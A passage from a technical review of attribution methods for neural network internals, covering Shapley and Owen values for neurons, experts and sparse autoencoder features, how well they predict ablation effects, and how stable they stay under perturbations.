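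Even the first result doesn't guarantee small changes. Ma and colleagues included each feature with probability 1/2, so only about 2% of their subsets had at most three or at least 13 of the 16 features. The Shapley value puts 37.5% of its weight on steps between subsets of those sizes. Interactions that appear mainly when almost all features are missing, such as those of backup heads, would barely affect their measurements but could greatly affect the scores.

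### Does the analyst choose the answer?

Ten features can be partitioned in 115,975 ways, and an analyst could search these for one that gives a preferred result. Zheng and colleagues note that there is no universally accepted way to partition a model's inputs, and the low silhouette scores suggest that the same is true of internal features. If so, an Owen value partly reflects the analyst's opinion about how to group the features.

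Shapley values depend on a choice similar to the choice of groups. Scoring every feature separately means accepting the SAE's division of the activation into features, which depends on the size of its dictionary. A partition makes such a choice visible, and the Owen value measures different things under different partitions. If the groups are $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c\}$, it compares knowing the state with knowing the relation. If they are $\{a\}$ and $\{b,c\}$, it measures what $a$ adds to a group that can already produce the answer, and 0 is the correct value for $a$.

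The reply is convincing only if readers know the members of each group. The statement "the Texas group contributed 0" would be misleading if another Texas feature was in the group for "capital of", and readers couldn't see the mistake from the group's name. When and how the analyst chose the partition also matters. Dependence clustering and ShapBPT use only the data, so the analyst can fix the groups before computing any scores. O-Shap merges regions according to the model's own outputs, so its groups are less independent of the result they help to explain. Even after choosing a method, the analyst can adjust a threshold or the number of groups.

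### Reporting scores over several partitions

Reporting scores for a series of partitions makes the choice of partition less important. Miroshnikov and colleagues index the series by a threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Every feature is separate at $\alpha = 0$, and the groups merge along the clustering tree as $\alpha$ rises. In the Texas example, the two copies merge first, and the score of $c$ falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The scores at different thresholds need not add up, because a group's score can conflict with its members' Shapley values. An analyst who needs them to add up can use Winter's value, or a similar recursive rule, for the whole tree.

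Comparing partitions requires no extra runs of the model if we already know the worth of every coalition, as for the ten heads that Aghilar and colleagues studied. Measuring every coalition of 16 features would take 65,536 runs. Ma and colleagues' pairwise predictions need far fewer, but they cannot show the effect of regrouping because they include only single-feature effects and pairwise interactions. Adding three-way interactions would raise the number of coefficients from 137 to 697.

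With more features, an analyst can move each feature whose group is in doubt to another plausible group and report the range of scores. In the Texas example, the score of $a$ ranges from 0 to 1/4, so whether it gets any credit depends on the partition. But $c$ gets at least 1/2, and at least as much as $a$ and $b$ together, under all five partitions.

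## Do scores for neurons, features and concepts predict what happens when these are changed?

A score can be stable under every sensible partition and still be wrong about the network. Researchers check a score by changing the part it was assigned to and observing how the network's behavior changes. In a removal test, they rank the parts by score, ablate the highest or lowest, and measure how much performance falls. In a prediction test, they compare each part's score with the measured effect of changing that part.

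A removal test is easier to pass, because any method that separates active parts from inactive ones will do fairly well, even if its individual scores are very inaccurate.

### Removing the highest-scoring parts

Ghorbani and Zou ran the best-known early removal test. They found that ablating the 30 filters with the highest Shapley values, out of 17,216, destroyed Inception-v3's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark.

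In ConceptSHAP, by Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues (2020), the players are concepts, each represented by a direction in a layer's activations. A coalition's value is how much of the model's accuracy its concepts can recover on their own. HINT, by Andong Wang and colleagues (2022), uses Shapley values to find the neurons that contribute most to detecting a concept. Pattarawat Chormai and colleagues (2022) split a layer's activations into subspaces that matter for a prediction and divide the credit among them. ConceptSHAP is the closest of these to a group score, because each concept is a single player.

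Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, estimated Shapley values for the parts of three kinds of network. They added parts in random orders and had absent parts contribute nothing. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the players were the 200 neurons of its hidden layer and the game's value was accuracy. They trained the network with and without a penalty on large weights, ten times each. Removing the 40 highest-scoring neurons reduced the penalized networks to chance accuracy, while the unpenalized networks still classified about half the digits correctly. Removing the other 160 neurons did not change the accuracy of the penalized networks and slightly reduced that of the unpenalized ones.

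The second network was Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts language model. Each of its 32 layers contains eight MLPs, called experts, and a router selects two of them for each token. The 256 experts were the players, and the game's value was performance on nine small tasks in arithmetic, language identification and recalling capital cities. Sampling 1,000 orders took almost nine days on one GPU.

Dixit and colleagues tested the scores by ranking the experts by arithmetic score and removing some of them while the model solved school mathematics problems that had not been used for scoring. Accuracy was about 65% before any removal. Removing the lowest-scoring expert raised it slightly, and removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered it by 14%. Removing a single high-scoring expert lowered it about as much as removing those 70, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero.

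Scores computed on simple sums carried over to word problems, which is encouraging. But the test compared only the experts at the top and bottom of one ranking. A count of how often the router selects each expert might have separated the two groups just as well.

*SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) compares a cooperative score with such counts, but does not use ablation to compute the score. The coalitions are the sets of experts that the router selects together, and a set's value is the number of tokens for which the router selects it. To estimate what an expert adds to a set, SHAPE subtracts from the set's value a scaled count of how many of the selected sets contain the other members. An expert therefore scores highly if its usual partners seldom appear without it. Zhang calls this a "Shapley-style" approximation and does not claim that it recovers the exact Shapley value.

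Zhang recorded the router's choices on 25 examples from each of seven benchmarks, then removed experts from three models without retraining them. The table gives the average benchmark score of one of these models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 40% of its experts removed.

| How experts were chosen for removal | Average score |
|---|---|
| None removed | 82.9 |
| SHAPE | 81.3 |
| EASY-EP (scores experts individually, using example tasks) | 79.1 |
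| Router weights | 59.3 |
| Selection counts | 57.3 |
| Random | 28.8 |

Simple counts did much worse than SHAPE, so SHAPE's scores carry more information than how often each expert is used. SHAPE's advantage over EASY-EP is less convincing. About nine-tenths of it comes from one benchmark of difficult science questions, on which SHAPE's pruned model scored nine points higher than the full model. On the other six benchmarks, each method did better on three.

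SHAPE shows that the router's pattern of selecting experts is a good guide to which ones a model can do without. Its scores provide little information about how any one expert affects an answer, because computing them doesn't involve running the model with an expert removed.

### Removing whole clusters

The third network that Dixit and colleagues studied generates pictures of faces, and its 1,987 filters were the players. They treated every pixel as a separate game, so a filter's score is a map the size of the picture. This needs no extra runs, because one run with some filters missing gives the value of the coalition of remaining filters for every pixel.

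They then calculated the correlation between each pair of filters' maps over 32 faces, ignored its sign, and clustered the filters with the Louvain algorithm, which finds tightly connected groups in a network. Because they ignored the sign, two filters with opposite effects on the same region can end up in the same cluster.

Removing a cluster that contributed to brown hair turned the hair blond, and removing one for blond hair turned it brown. Removing a cluster for teeth changed an open smile into a closed one. Removing the clusters for eyes and teeth together also closed the smile, but a dark shape appeared around the eyes.

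The maps thus showed where the picture would change, but not what it would change to. We can't predict from a score that credits a cluster with brown hair that the rest of the network will produce blond hair instead. The evidence is limited to example pictures, with no measurements and no comparison with random clusters of the same size. The Owen value also requires groups that an analyst chose beforehand, which the experiment doesn't test because its clusters came from the scores.

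Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025), in *Hedonic Neurons*, did test a complete partition of neurons. They fine-tuned three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to score how well a document matches a search query, and divided the neurons of each fine-tuned layer into groups. To do this they used hedonic games, in which players (here, neurons) have preferences about whom to join, and looked for a partition in which no set of players would all do better by forming their own group. Game theorists call such a partition stable, but this differs from the stability of an attribution.

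One of their measures of how much neurons $i$ and $j$ belong together is

$$\phi_{ij} = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell_{-\{i,j\}} - \ell_{-i} - \ell_{-j} + \ell\bigr],$$

where $\ell$ is a document's score, read out immediately after the layer, and the subscripts list ablated neurons. Ablation here means restoring a neuron's weights from before fine-tuning.

The formula gives a positive value when two neurons are substitutes, although Chowdhury and colleagues interpret a positive value as a sign that the neurons produce something together that neither could produce alone. If either neuron is enough for an output of 1, then $\phi_{ij} = -(0 - 1 - 1 + 1) = 1$, whereas if both are required, $\phi_{ij} = -(0 - 0 - 0 + 1) = -1$. The method should therefore group the two copies of a Texas feature together, which suits an analyst who wants a score for Texas.

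Removing one of these hedonic groups had a much larger effect than removing a cluster of neurons with similar activations. On a separate set of queries, it lowered a standard measure of ranking quality, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.14 to 0.17. Removing a cluster lowered it by 0.03 to 0.04, and removing a random group lowered it by 0.01 to 0.02. The random groups had the same range of sizes as the hedonic groups. There were as many clusters as hedonic groups, but their sizes were not matched. The larger effect is also partly built into the method, which is designed to find neurons that do more damage when removed together than their separate effects would suggest.

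### Shapley values for 116 features in GPT-2 Small

Xie and Al-Moubayed ran the most direct prediction test for SAE features. They used sentences from movie reviews, labelled positive or negative, and an SAE with 32,768 features on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They trained two probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations) to predict the label from the features active at the last token.

The first probe was linear and correct on 76% of validation sentences. The second was a small neural network with an accuracy of 74%. It used only 116 features, each active on at least 5% of sentences and with a nonzero weight in the linear probe.

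The game was the probe's output before conversion into a probability. Xie and Al-Moubayed used marginal removal with 100 reference sentences. They calculated exact Shapley values for the linear probe and used an approximation called DeepSHAP for the other probe. They then averaged each feature's scores over 2,000 sentences.

To measure the features' real effects, they intervened on GPT-2 itself. They either set a feature to zero or steered it by adding a fixed amount to its activation, then recorded how much the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful" changed. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and these changes when they steered each of the 116 features at the last token. Bold correlations are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

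| Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, linear probe | **0.256** | −0.054 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | **0.410** |
| Shapley values, neural probe | **0.279** | −0.157 |

The Shapley values partly predicted which features had large effects, but not whether those effects were positive or negative. In a smaller test, Xie and Al-Moubayed ablated 20 randomly chosen features. The correlations with the size of the effect were −0.045 for the linear probe and 0.194 for the neural one, but 20 features are too few to distinguish a moderate correlation from zero.

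The missing direction probably comes from the averaging. For a linear probe, a feature's score on a sentence is its weight $w_j$ times the difference between its activation and its average over the reference sentences. Averaging over the test sentences gives

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,\bigl(\bar{x}_j^{\text{test}} - \bar{x}_j^{\text{reference}}\bigr).$$

Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same collection, so the two averages differ only by chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and an average activation of 0.50 in the test sentences. Its score is 0.06 if its average in the reference sentences is 0.47, but −0.06 if a different 100 reference sentences give an average of 0.53. The sign of $\Phi_j$ is therefore mostly noise, and we should expect a directional correlation near zero whatever GPT-2 does. The size of $\Phi_j$ is still somewhat informative, because it tends to be larger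 for features with large weights and variable activations.

Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared them with the effects of ablation on 100 sentences. Among active features, the average correlation with the size of the effect was 0.20 for the linear probe and 0.08 for the neural one, and the correlation with its direction was 0.14 and 0.09, respectively. When inactive features were included, the linear probe's correlation with size rose to 0.41, but ablating an inactive feature does nothing, so a method can appear accurate just by identifying which features are active.

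Xie and Al-Moubayed also made two kinds of controlled edit, each to 100 pairs of sentences. They either deleted the only sentiment word in a review or added a clause such as "it was wonderful". They then tested whether the scores could identify the features whose activations the edit had changed, using AUROC, the probability that a changed feature gets a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC was 0.792 when they added a clause but only 0.520 when they deleted a word.

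This part of the study covers which features changed, not how they affected the output. To test the effect on the output, the study correlated each feature's score with how much of the edit's effect disappeared when that feature was ablated. The correlation was 0.536 for insertions and 0.254 for deletions.

Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word changes many features slightly, so no single change is easy to detect. There may also be a simpler reason. If the deleted word's feature is off in the edited sentence, its Shapley value for the linear probe is $-w_j\bar{x}_j^{\text{reference}}$, whether or not the feature was active before the edit.

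### A probe is not the model

Xie and Al-Moubayed computed Shapley values for a sentiment probe's output but tested them by measuring GPT-2's output, because they wanted to know whether the values are informative about the language model. They show that the values poorly predict how features affect GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

For the linear probe, each sentence's Shapley values correctly predict how the probe's output would change if a feature were set to its reference average. The results therefore do not show that Shapley values are unfaithful to the function used to compute them. A fair test of Shapley values for GPT-2 would use the difference between the two logits as the game. That difference is an imperfect measure of sentiment, since it moved in the expected direction for only 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions.

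Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why probes and interventions can disagree. Suppose two activations are always equal in natural data, and the model's output depends only on the second, rising by 1 whenever it does. A probe on the first activation will show the same relationship, but changing that activation alone has no effect. They prove that if an intervention moves activations in a direction in which they never naturally vary, statistics of natural activations and outputs cannot determine its effect without further assumptions about the model.

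They then compared two ways of predicting the effect of ablating a single SAE feature in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1. One was a linear probe. The other multiplied the change in the feature's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's output changes with that activation. Among ablations that had an effect, the gradient method correctly predicted the direction of the effect 91% to 97% of the time, and the probe only 17% to 35%.

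The probe's rate is below 50% because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as wrong. Their probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change if a feature is active only on earlier ones. In three of the four models, the gradient method predicted an effect and the probe predicted almost none in 29% to 37% of all ablations. Xie and Al-Moubayed also used probes that read only the last token, and their correlations were somewhat higher when they steered only that token.

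Rankings can also fail to predict the effects of ablation. Gemma-2-9B gave a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a statistical importance method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

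Gradients have limits too, because they describe only the effects of small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered a feature by as much as its highest observed activation, their gradient predictions remained useful. At five times that amount, most of the predictions were wrong by more than half.

To test rankings of attention heads and MLPs, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) measures how much of a model's performance the top-ranked parts recover. On four grammar tasks, multiplying each activation by a single gradient scored 1.10 to 1.26. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual activation, scored almost the same. On four arithmetic tasks, the single gradient scored 0.14 each time, while integrated gradients scored 0.91 to 1.20.

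### Scores from the model's own output

The experiments by Ma and colleagues on the 16 most active SAE features avoid the mismatch because the game's value is the language model's output. Ma and colleagues do not report Shapley values, but their simplest prediction adds up one number per feature, with every combination of features equally likely. The best such numbers are the features' Banzhaf values, which weight all coalitions equally. We can therefore read the experiments as a test of how well Banzhaf values predict what happens when several features are removed at once.

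At the layers used for the main tests, these values ranked new combinations of features almost perfectly. On average, the predicted change from the intact model had the wrong sign for 9% of combinations, or 5% when pairwise interactions were included.

This result is much better than Xie and Al-Moubayed's, and using the right game is a plausible reason. But the studies also differ in other ways. Ma and colleagues fitted new scores for every prompt, removed about eight features at a time (which has larger effects than changing one), and tested the scores on the same kind of intervention used to fit them.

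Predictions were usually worse for features in earlier layers, whose effects pass through more of the network. On a simple copying task in GPT-2 Small, single-feature effects left about 30% of the variation unexplained at layer 4 but only 1% at layer 10. Llama-3.1 8B was an exception, with 20% unexplained at layer 8 and 26% at layer 27.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether SAE features are better players than arbitrary directions. They rotated the 16 features' contributions to the activation, which produced 16 new contributions with the same sum that span the same space. In all 18 combinations of model and task, individual effects explained more of the variation with the original features than with the rotated directions. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, they left 2% of the variation unexplained with SAE features and 12% with the rotated directions.

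### An impossibility theorem

Even a score based on the right game may not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model's output would respond to a small change in one input. A loan applicant might want such a prediction to learn whether a slightly higher income would help.

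The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if it satisfies efficiency, meaning that its scores add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions $f_j$ of single features, each feature gets the score it would have if its own function were the whole model. In a model of that kind, the two properties together fix the score of feature $j$:

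$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)].$$

This score depends on the function's value at the current input and its average over the baseline, but not on its slope. Suppose a feature has the value 3 and the baseline is 0. In one model, the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 3, and continues to rise after that. In another, the output also starts at 0 but rises to 2 when the feature is 2, then falls to 1 when the feature is 3, and continues to fall. The feature's score is 1 in both models, although a small increase in the feature raises the output of the first and lowers that of the second.

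Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a limit on any test that uses only the scores. If a user who sees these scores concludes with probability $h$ that the output is falling, the user is right about the falling model with probability $h$ and about the rising model with probability $1-h$. These two probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the scores and tossed a coin.

Marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Marginal Owen values are too, because in a sum of separate functions a feature adds the same amount to every coalition, whichever orders we average over. The theorem therefore still applies when features are grouped. Conditional Shapley values are not linear in this sense when features are correlated, but they equal the marginal ones when features are independent, so the example applies to them too.

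The proof assumes that the feature can take a range of values around its current one, and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes functions that bend as in the example, which neural networks with ReLU units can represent. The theorem is about inputs, but the same argument works for the features of one layer if we treat the later layers as the model.

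For internal features, the most important reply to the theorem is that setting a feature to its baseline is not a small change. In the example, moving the feature from 3 to 0 lowers the output by 1 in both models, which matches the score. Scores are therefore better suited to predicting the effects of ablation than of steering, provided the ablation uses the same baseline as the game. This argument is weaker when features interact, because a Shapley or Owen value averages a feature's effect over coalitions, and that average may differ from the effect of removing the feature from the intact network.

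Another reply is that the theorem describes the worst case, and that someone who knows a model is close to linear can infer its slope from a score. Bilodeau and colleagues accept this for linear models, but they found that complete and linear methods often failed on average, both for random polynomials and for models trained on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs. This is easy to do inside a network, where a researcher can ablate or steer any feature directly. The scores are then mainly useful for summarizing many possible ablations or choosing which ones to run.

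Groups do help with a different limitation, which is that adding up scores for single features can mispredict the output when some features are removed. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) examines how well a sum of scores can predict the output for every subset of features. Take the model $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$, with every feature equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. The Shapley values are 1/2, 1 and 1/2, and their absolute errors over all subsets add up to 4. The best possible scores for single features are 0, 1 and 0, which still give a total error of 2. If we give a score of 1 to each of the groups $\{x_1,x_2\}$ and $\{x_2,x_3\}$, and count a group only when all its members are present, the error is 0.

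You et al. prove that suitable groups can achieve this for any polynomial. But the groups in this example overlap, which a partition does not allow. None of the five partitions of the three features reduces the error below 2. An SAE feature involved in two separate mechanisms would cause the same problem for Owen values.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related result about rankings. Equally good models may rank two strongly correlated features in opposite orders. No ranking can then match each model, stay the same across the models and order every pair of features. Reporting one score for the two features as a group avoids the conflict because it doesn't rank one above the other.

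### Owen values for internal features

No published study appears to compute Owen values for neurons, attention heads or SAE features, or to test whether such values predict the effects of interventions. The closest studies each lack something such a test would need.

Chowdhury and colleagues partition neurons and remove whole groups, but they do not divide credit among or within the groups. Their results suggest that some partitions pick out neurons that matter together, but not that Owen values would score those groups correctly. Dixit and colleagues chose their clusters only after computing Shapley values. Xie and Al-Moubayed compute Shapley values for SAE features, but for the wrong output and without groups. Ma and colleagues use the right output and many coalitions, but also without groups. The ten-head experiment on GPT-2 Small has enough data to compute exact Owen values, but covers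 only one task.

A direct test would take little compute. With 16 SAE features in four groups of four, exact Owen values require 464 coalitions per prompt, compared with the 384 that Ma and colleagues sampled. A researcher could fix the groups beforehand, compute the scores from the model's own output, and check them against new ablations of single features and whole groups. Repeating the test with random groups of the same sizes would show whether the choice of groups improved the predictions.

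## How far do the scores move under small perturbations?

Scores that predict the effects of ablations well are still hard to use if they change a lot when someone rewords the prompt, picks different reference prompts or retrains the SAE. Replacing the model with one that gives similar outputs, or redrawing the groups, raises different problems.

### Measuring stability

The most direct measure is the largest change in the scores per unit of change in the input. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of scores for input $x$, the measure is

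$$\max_{\|x-x'\|\le r} \frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|},$$

where $r$ limits the size of the perturbation. Researchers usually try a limited number of perturbations, so they may miss the worst one.

Other measures compare rankings. Rank correlation is 1 if two lists of scores put the features in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. Top-feature overlap compares only which features have the highest scores. Many papers report it as the Jaccard index, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Some divide by the size of one set instead, so their figures are not directly comparable. If two sets of ten features have five in common, the Jaccard index is 1/3, while dividing by the size of one set gives 1/2.

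These measures can disagree. Suppose three features score 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and the input then moves by a distance of 0.1.

| | Two features swap places | All scores double |
|---|---|---|
| New scores | 0.49, 0.50, 0.01 | 1.00, 0.98, 0.02 |
| Change per unit of input change | 0.14 | 7.0 |
| Rank correlation | 0.5 | 1 |
| Overlap of the top feature | 0 | 1 |

In the first case the scores hardly move, but a reader who looks only at the top feature sees a different explanation. Grouping the first two features would remove the problem, since their scores add up to 0.99 both times.

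Soft stability instead measures how often a model's prediction stays the same when features are added to those an explanation selected. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, keep only the features that an explanation selects as important, then restore up to $r$ of the others at random. In one of their examples, an image classifier recognizes a loggerhead sea turtle from the selected parts of a photograph, but restoring three more parts changes its answer to "coral reef". About 740 random trials are enough to estimate how often the prediction stays the same to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features.

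Soft stability measures how stable the prediction is, so an explanation can have high soft stability even if a slightly different photograph would produce very different scores.

### A bound for marginal removal

For some models, we can limit how far a score moves without testing any perturbations. A model is $L$-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its inputs. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the players' values before and after a perturbation. Under marginal removal, both games draw the missing values from the same reference data, so the worth of any coalition $S$ changes by at most

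$$\mathbb{E}\bigl|f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) - f(x'_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr| \le L\,\|x_S - x'_S\| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

This is a lemma in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023), which also covers fixed baselines. A marginal contribution is the difference between the worths of two coalitions, so it changes by at most twice as much. An Owen value is an average of marginal contributions, and an average can't change by more than the largest change among the things averaged. Therefore

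$$|\mathrm{Ow}_i(x) - \mathrm{Ow}_i(x')| \le 2L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) goes through the same steps for Shapley values with a baseline of zero. The steps don't depend on which orderings the average includes, so they also work for Owen values.

The same bound holds for a whole group, because a group is a single player in the quotient game. Its score therefore changes by at most $2L\|x-x'\|$, however many members it has. Adding up the separate bounds for its $s$ members gives a weaker bound, $2Ls\|x-x'\|$. With $L = 1$, ten members and a perturbation of size 0.01, the group bound is 0.02 and the summed bound is 0.2. The members' Owen values add up to the group's score, so if each value changes by nearly as much as its own bound allows, the changes must partly cancel.

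The sum of the members' ordinary Shapley values has a weaker guarantee than the sum of their Owen values. Owen values use only orders that keep the group's members consecutive, so the group forms a single run. In a random order of all $n$ players, outsiders can split a group of $s$ members into several runs. The marginal contributions telescope within each run, so each run's total can change by at most $2L\|x-x'\|$. The expected number of runs is $s(n-s+1)/n$, or 3.25 for a group of four among 16 players.

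A group's score has the same limit as the score of any one member, so this doesn't mean that the group's score is more stable. The exception is a group of all the players. Its score is $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, and only the first term depends on $x$, so its limit is $L\|x-x'\|$.

Conditional removal has a weaker guarantee, because changing the features that remain also changes the distribution of the missing ones. For a model that outputs a probability, Lin and colleagues replace $L$ with $L + 2M$, where $M$ measures how quickly that distribution can change. For two normally distributed features with variance 1, their formula gives $M = 0$ if they are independent, about 1.5 at a correlation of 0.9, and about 5 at 0.99. Conditional removal can therefore be less stable when the input changes, even though it is safer when the model changes.

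The bound is often too loose to be informative. Calculating $L$ exactly is usually infeasible for a deep network, and Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as overly conservative in many cases. Khan and colleagues instead ask how often the Lipschitz condition holds for nearby pairs of inputs. But the condition must hold for ablated inputs as well as natural ones, and a network may respond less smoothly to combinations of activations that it doesn't normally receive.

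### Features that switch on and off

The bound depends on how much the players' values change. If the players are SAE features, a tiny change in the network's activations can produce a large change in those values.

An SAE first calculates a raw value for each feature, then sets most of these values to zero. With ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, a feature rises gradually from zero as its raw value becomes positive. Two other common rules, JumpReLU and TopK, can switch a feature abruptly between zero and a nonzero value. JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest values.

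Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the output rises by 1 for each unit of the feature. If the raw value goes from 0.499 to 0.501, the feature jumps from 0 to 0.501, and so does its score under zero ablation. The score changes about 250 times as much as the raw value. Halving the step roughly doubles this ratio, so it has no upper bound.

While the feature was off, the missing 0.5 was part of the SAE's reconstruction error. If that error is kept in every coalition, even the total score of all the features jumps when the feature turns on. The jump can be small relative to a large group's score. If the other members score 9 in total, for example, the group's score rises by only about 6%. But the group's score stays the same only if another member's score changes by the opposite amount, or if the reconstruction error is itself a member.

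TopK often produces such opposite changes, because one feature must turn off for another to turn on. Suppose the SAE keeps only the two most active features on a prompt, and the "capital of" feature $c$ is always one of them. If a slight rewording changes the raw values of the two copies of the Texas feature, $a$ and $b$, from 1.00 and 0.99 to 0.99 and 1.00, then $a$ turns off and $b$ turns on.

| Score under zero ablation | Before | After |
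|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Group {a, b}, with c separate** | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Group {b, c}, with a separate** | 1/2 | 1 |

The group $\{a,b\}$ absorbs the switch. The group $\{b,c\}$ doubles its score, although the network has done almost exactly the same thing both times.

As with feature splitting, what matters is the sum of the vectors that a group's features add to the activation. Call this sum $g_j$ for group $j$, and let $h$ be the layer's activation. If the later layers are $L$-Lipschitz and the reconstruction error stays in place, a group's score under zero ablation changes by at most

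$$2L\Bigl(\|\Delta h\| + \sum_j \|\Delta g_j\|\Bigr),$$

where $\Delta$ means the change caused by the perturbation. The features inside a group can switch freely without affecting this limit if their sum stays the same.

Real features are seldom perfect copies of each other. If a feature with activation $r$ turns off and another turns on with the same activation, the group's sum changes by $r\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their directions. This change is $0.32r$ for a cosine of 0.95 and $0.77r$ for a cosine of 0.7. At 0.7, the group's change is less than a quarter smaller than the change of $r$ in each feature.

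### Measured effects of changing the input

None of the experiments below measured Owen values for internal features, and few of them involved groups of any kind.

Work on this problem began with saliency maps, which show how much each pixel of an image contributed to a prediction. In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou showed that minor changes to an image could transform its map while the prediction stayed the same. Many of the methods studied at the time used gradients, and a network's gradient can change suddenly even where its output changes smoothly, so a Lipschitz output is not enough to make these methods stable.

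Lin and colleagues found that a penalty on large weights, which tends to lower $L$, made the Shapley values of input features more stable. When they replaced trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, the removal-based scores changed faster than those of two gradient-based methods. This is a good sign, because scores that stay the same when the weights are randomized can't be explaining the model.

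*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) measured the stability of several gradient methods on 100 images, with 50 small random perturbations of each. The table gives the results for the image classifier ResNet101. The relative measure divides the proportional change in the attribution map by the proportional change in the image.

| Method | Largest change in the map | Largest relative change |
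|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.687 | 30.3 |
| SmoothGrad (averages over noisy copies of the image) | 0.139 | 102.3 |
| IDGI (weights pixels by squared gradient) | 0.010 | 18.7 |
| ERIG (the new method) | 0.00009 | 1.1 |

SmoothGrad is about five times more stable than integrated gradients by the absolute measure but three times less stable by the relative one. The absolute measure depends on the size of the scores, so a method could improve its result by dividing every score by ten. ERIG beats integrated gradients by a factor of about 8,000 on the absolute measure and 28 on the relative one, which is the fairer comparison. ERIG is much more stable but barely more faithful. On tests that add or remove the highest-ranked pixels, its average lead over the best competing method was 0.44%.

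For internal features, the first question is whether the same features are active on similar texts. For each SAE feature, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 passages that activated it and had a language model write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the proportion of the new passages that activate it. On a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million.

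In the larger dictionaries, a feature is off on roughly one in seven passages that resemble those that activate it, and under zero ablation its score on those passages is 0. Even among 1,347 features whose activations were easy to predict from a description, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. To check that the new passages were suitable, Tian and colleagues had people judge 62 that failed to activate the relevant feature. The judges rated 79% of these indistinguishable from passages that did activate it, compared with 83% for real activating passages.

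These averages may be too high for SAE features in general, because the experiment excluded rare features and those that needed a long context. Together, these made up 79% of features in the million-feature SAEs. SAEs that use ReLU were among the least sensitive, so an activation function without abrupt jumps doesn't ensure that a feature is active whenever its concept appears.

Groups might help here, because one feature may be active when another is not. If three features for the same concept each missed 14% of relevant passages independently, all three would miss the same passage only 0.3% of the time. But features that absorb or replace one another are not independent. Tian and colleagues suggested studying the sensitivity of groups but did not measure it.

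A deliberate attack can change SAE features more than ordinary rewording does. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) used an optimizer to replace or add one token in a short text. Some attacks aimed to change as many of the most active features as possible. Others aimed to make those features match the ones for an unrelated text, or to turn a chosen feature on or off. The attacks succeeded in most scenarios on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, with little effect on the underlying activations. In one example, replacing a single token doubled the overlap between the features of two unrelated texts.

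The SAEs in these tests used JumpReLU or TopK, which switch features on and off abruptly, and that may be part of the explanation. Li and colleagues measured which features were active, not how much credit each received. Their overlap measure counts a feature near the cutoff as much as one that determines the answer, so attribution scores could be more stable than the list of active features. They could also be less stable, if the attack turned off the features with the largest effects.

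In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) compared attribution graphs for different prompts. The graphs trace which internal features contribute to a probe's score for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning or truthfulness. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reproduces the outputs of a network's MLPs. Across 100 prompts per concept, the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared in the graphs 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

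Palit and colleagues conclude that the graphs share a stable core. However, a random feature is a weak baseline, because many features in a dictionary are rarely active. The most important toxicity feature was present on only about half of the prompts, and three of the main truthfulness features were each present on 14% to 21%, so even the core changes considerably from prompt to prompt.

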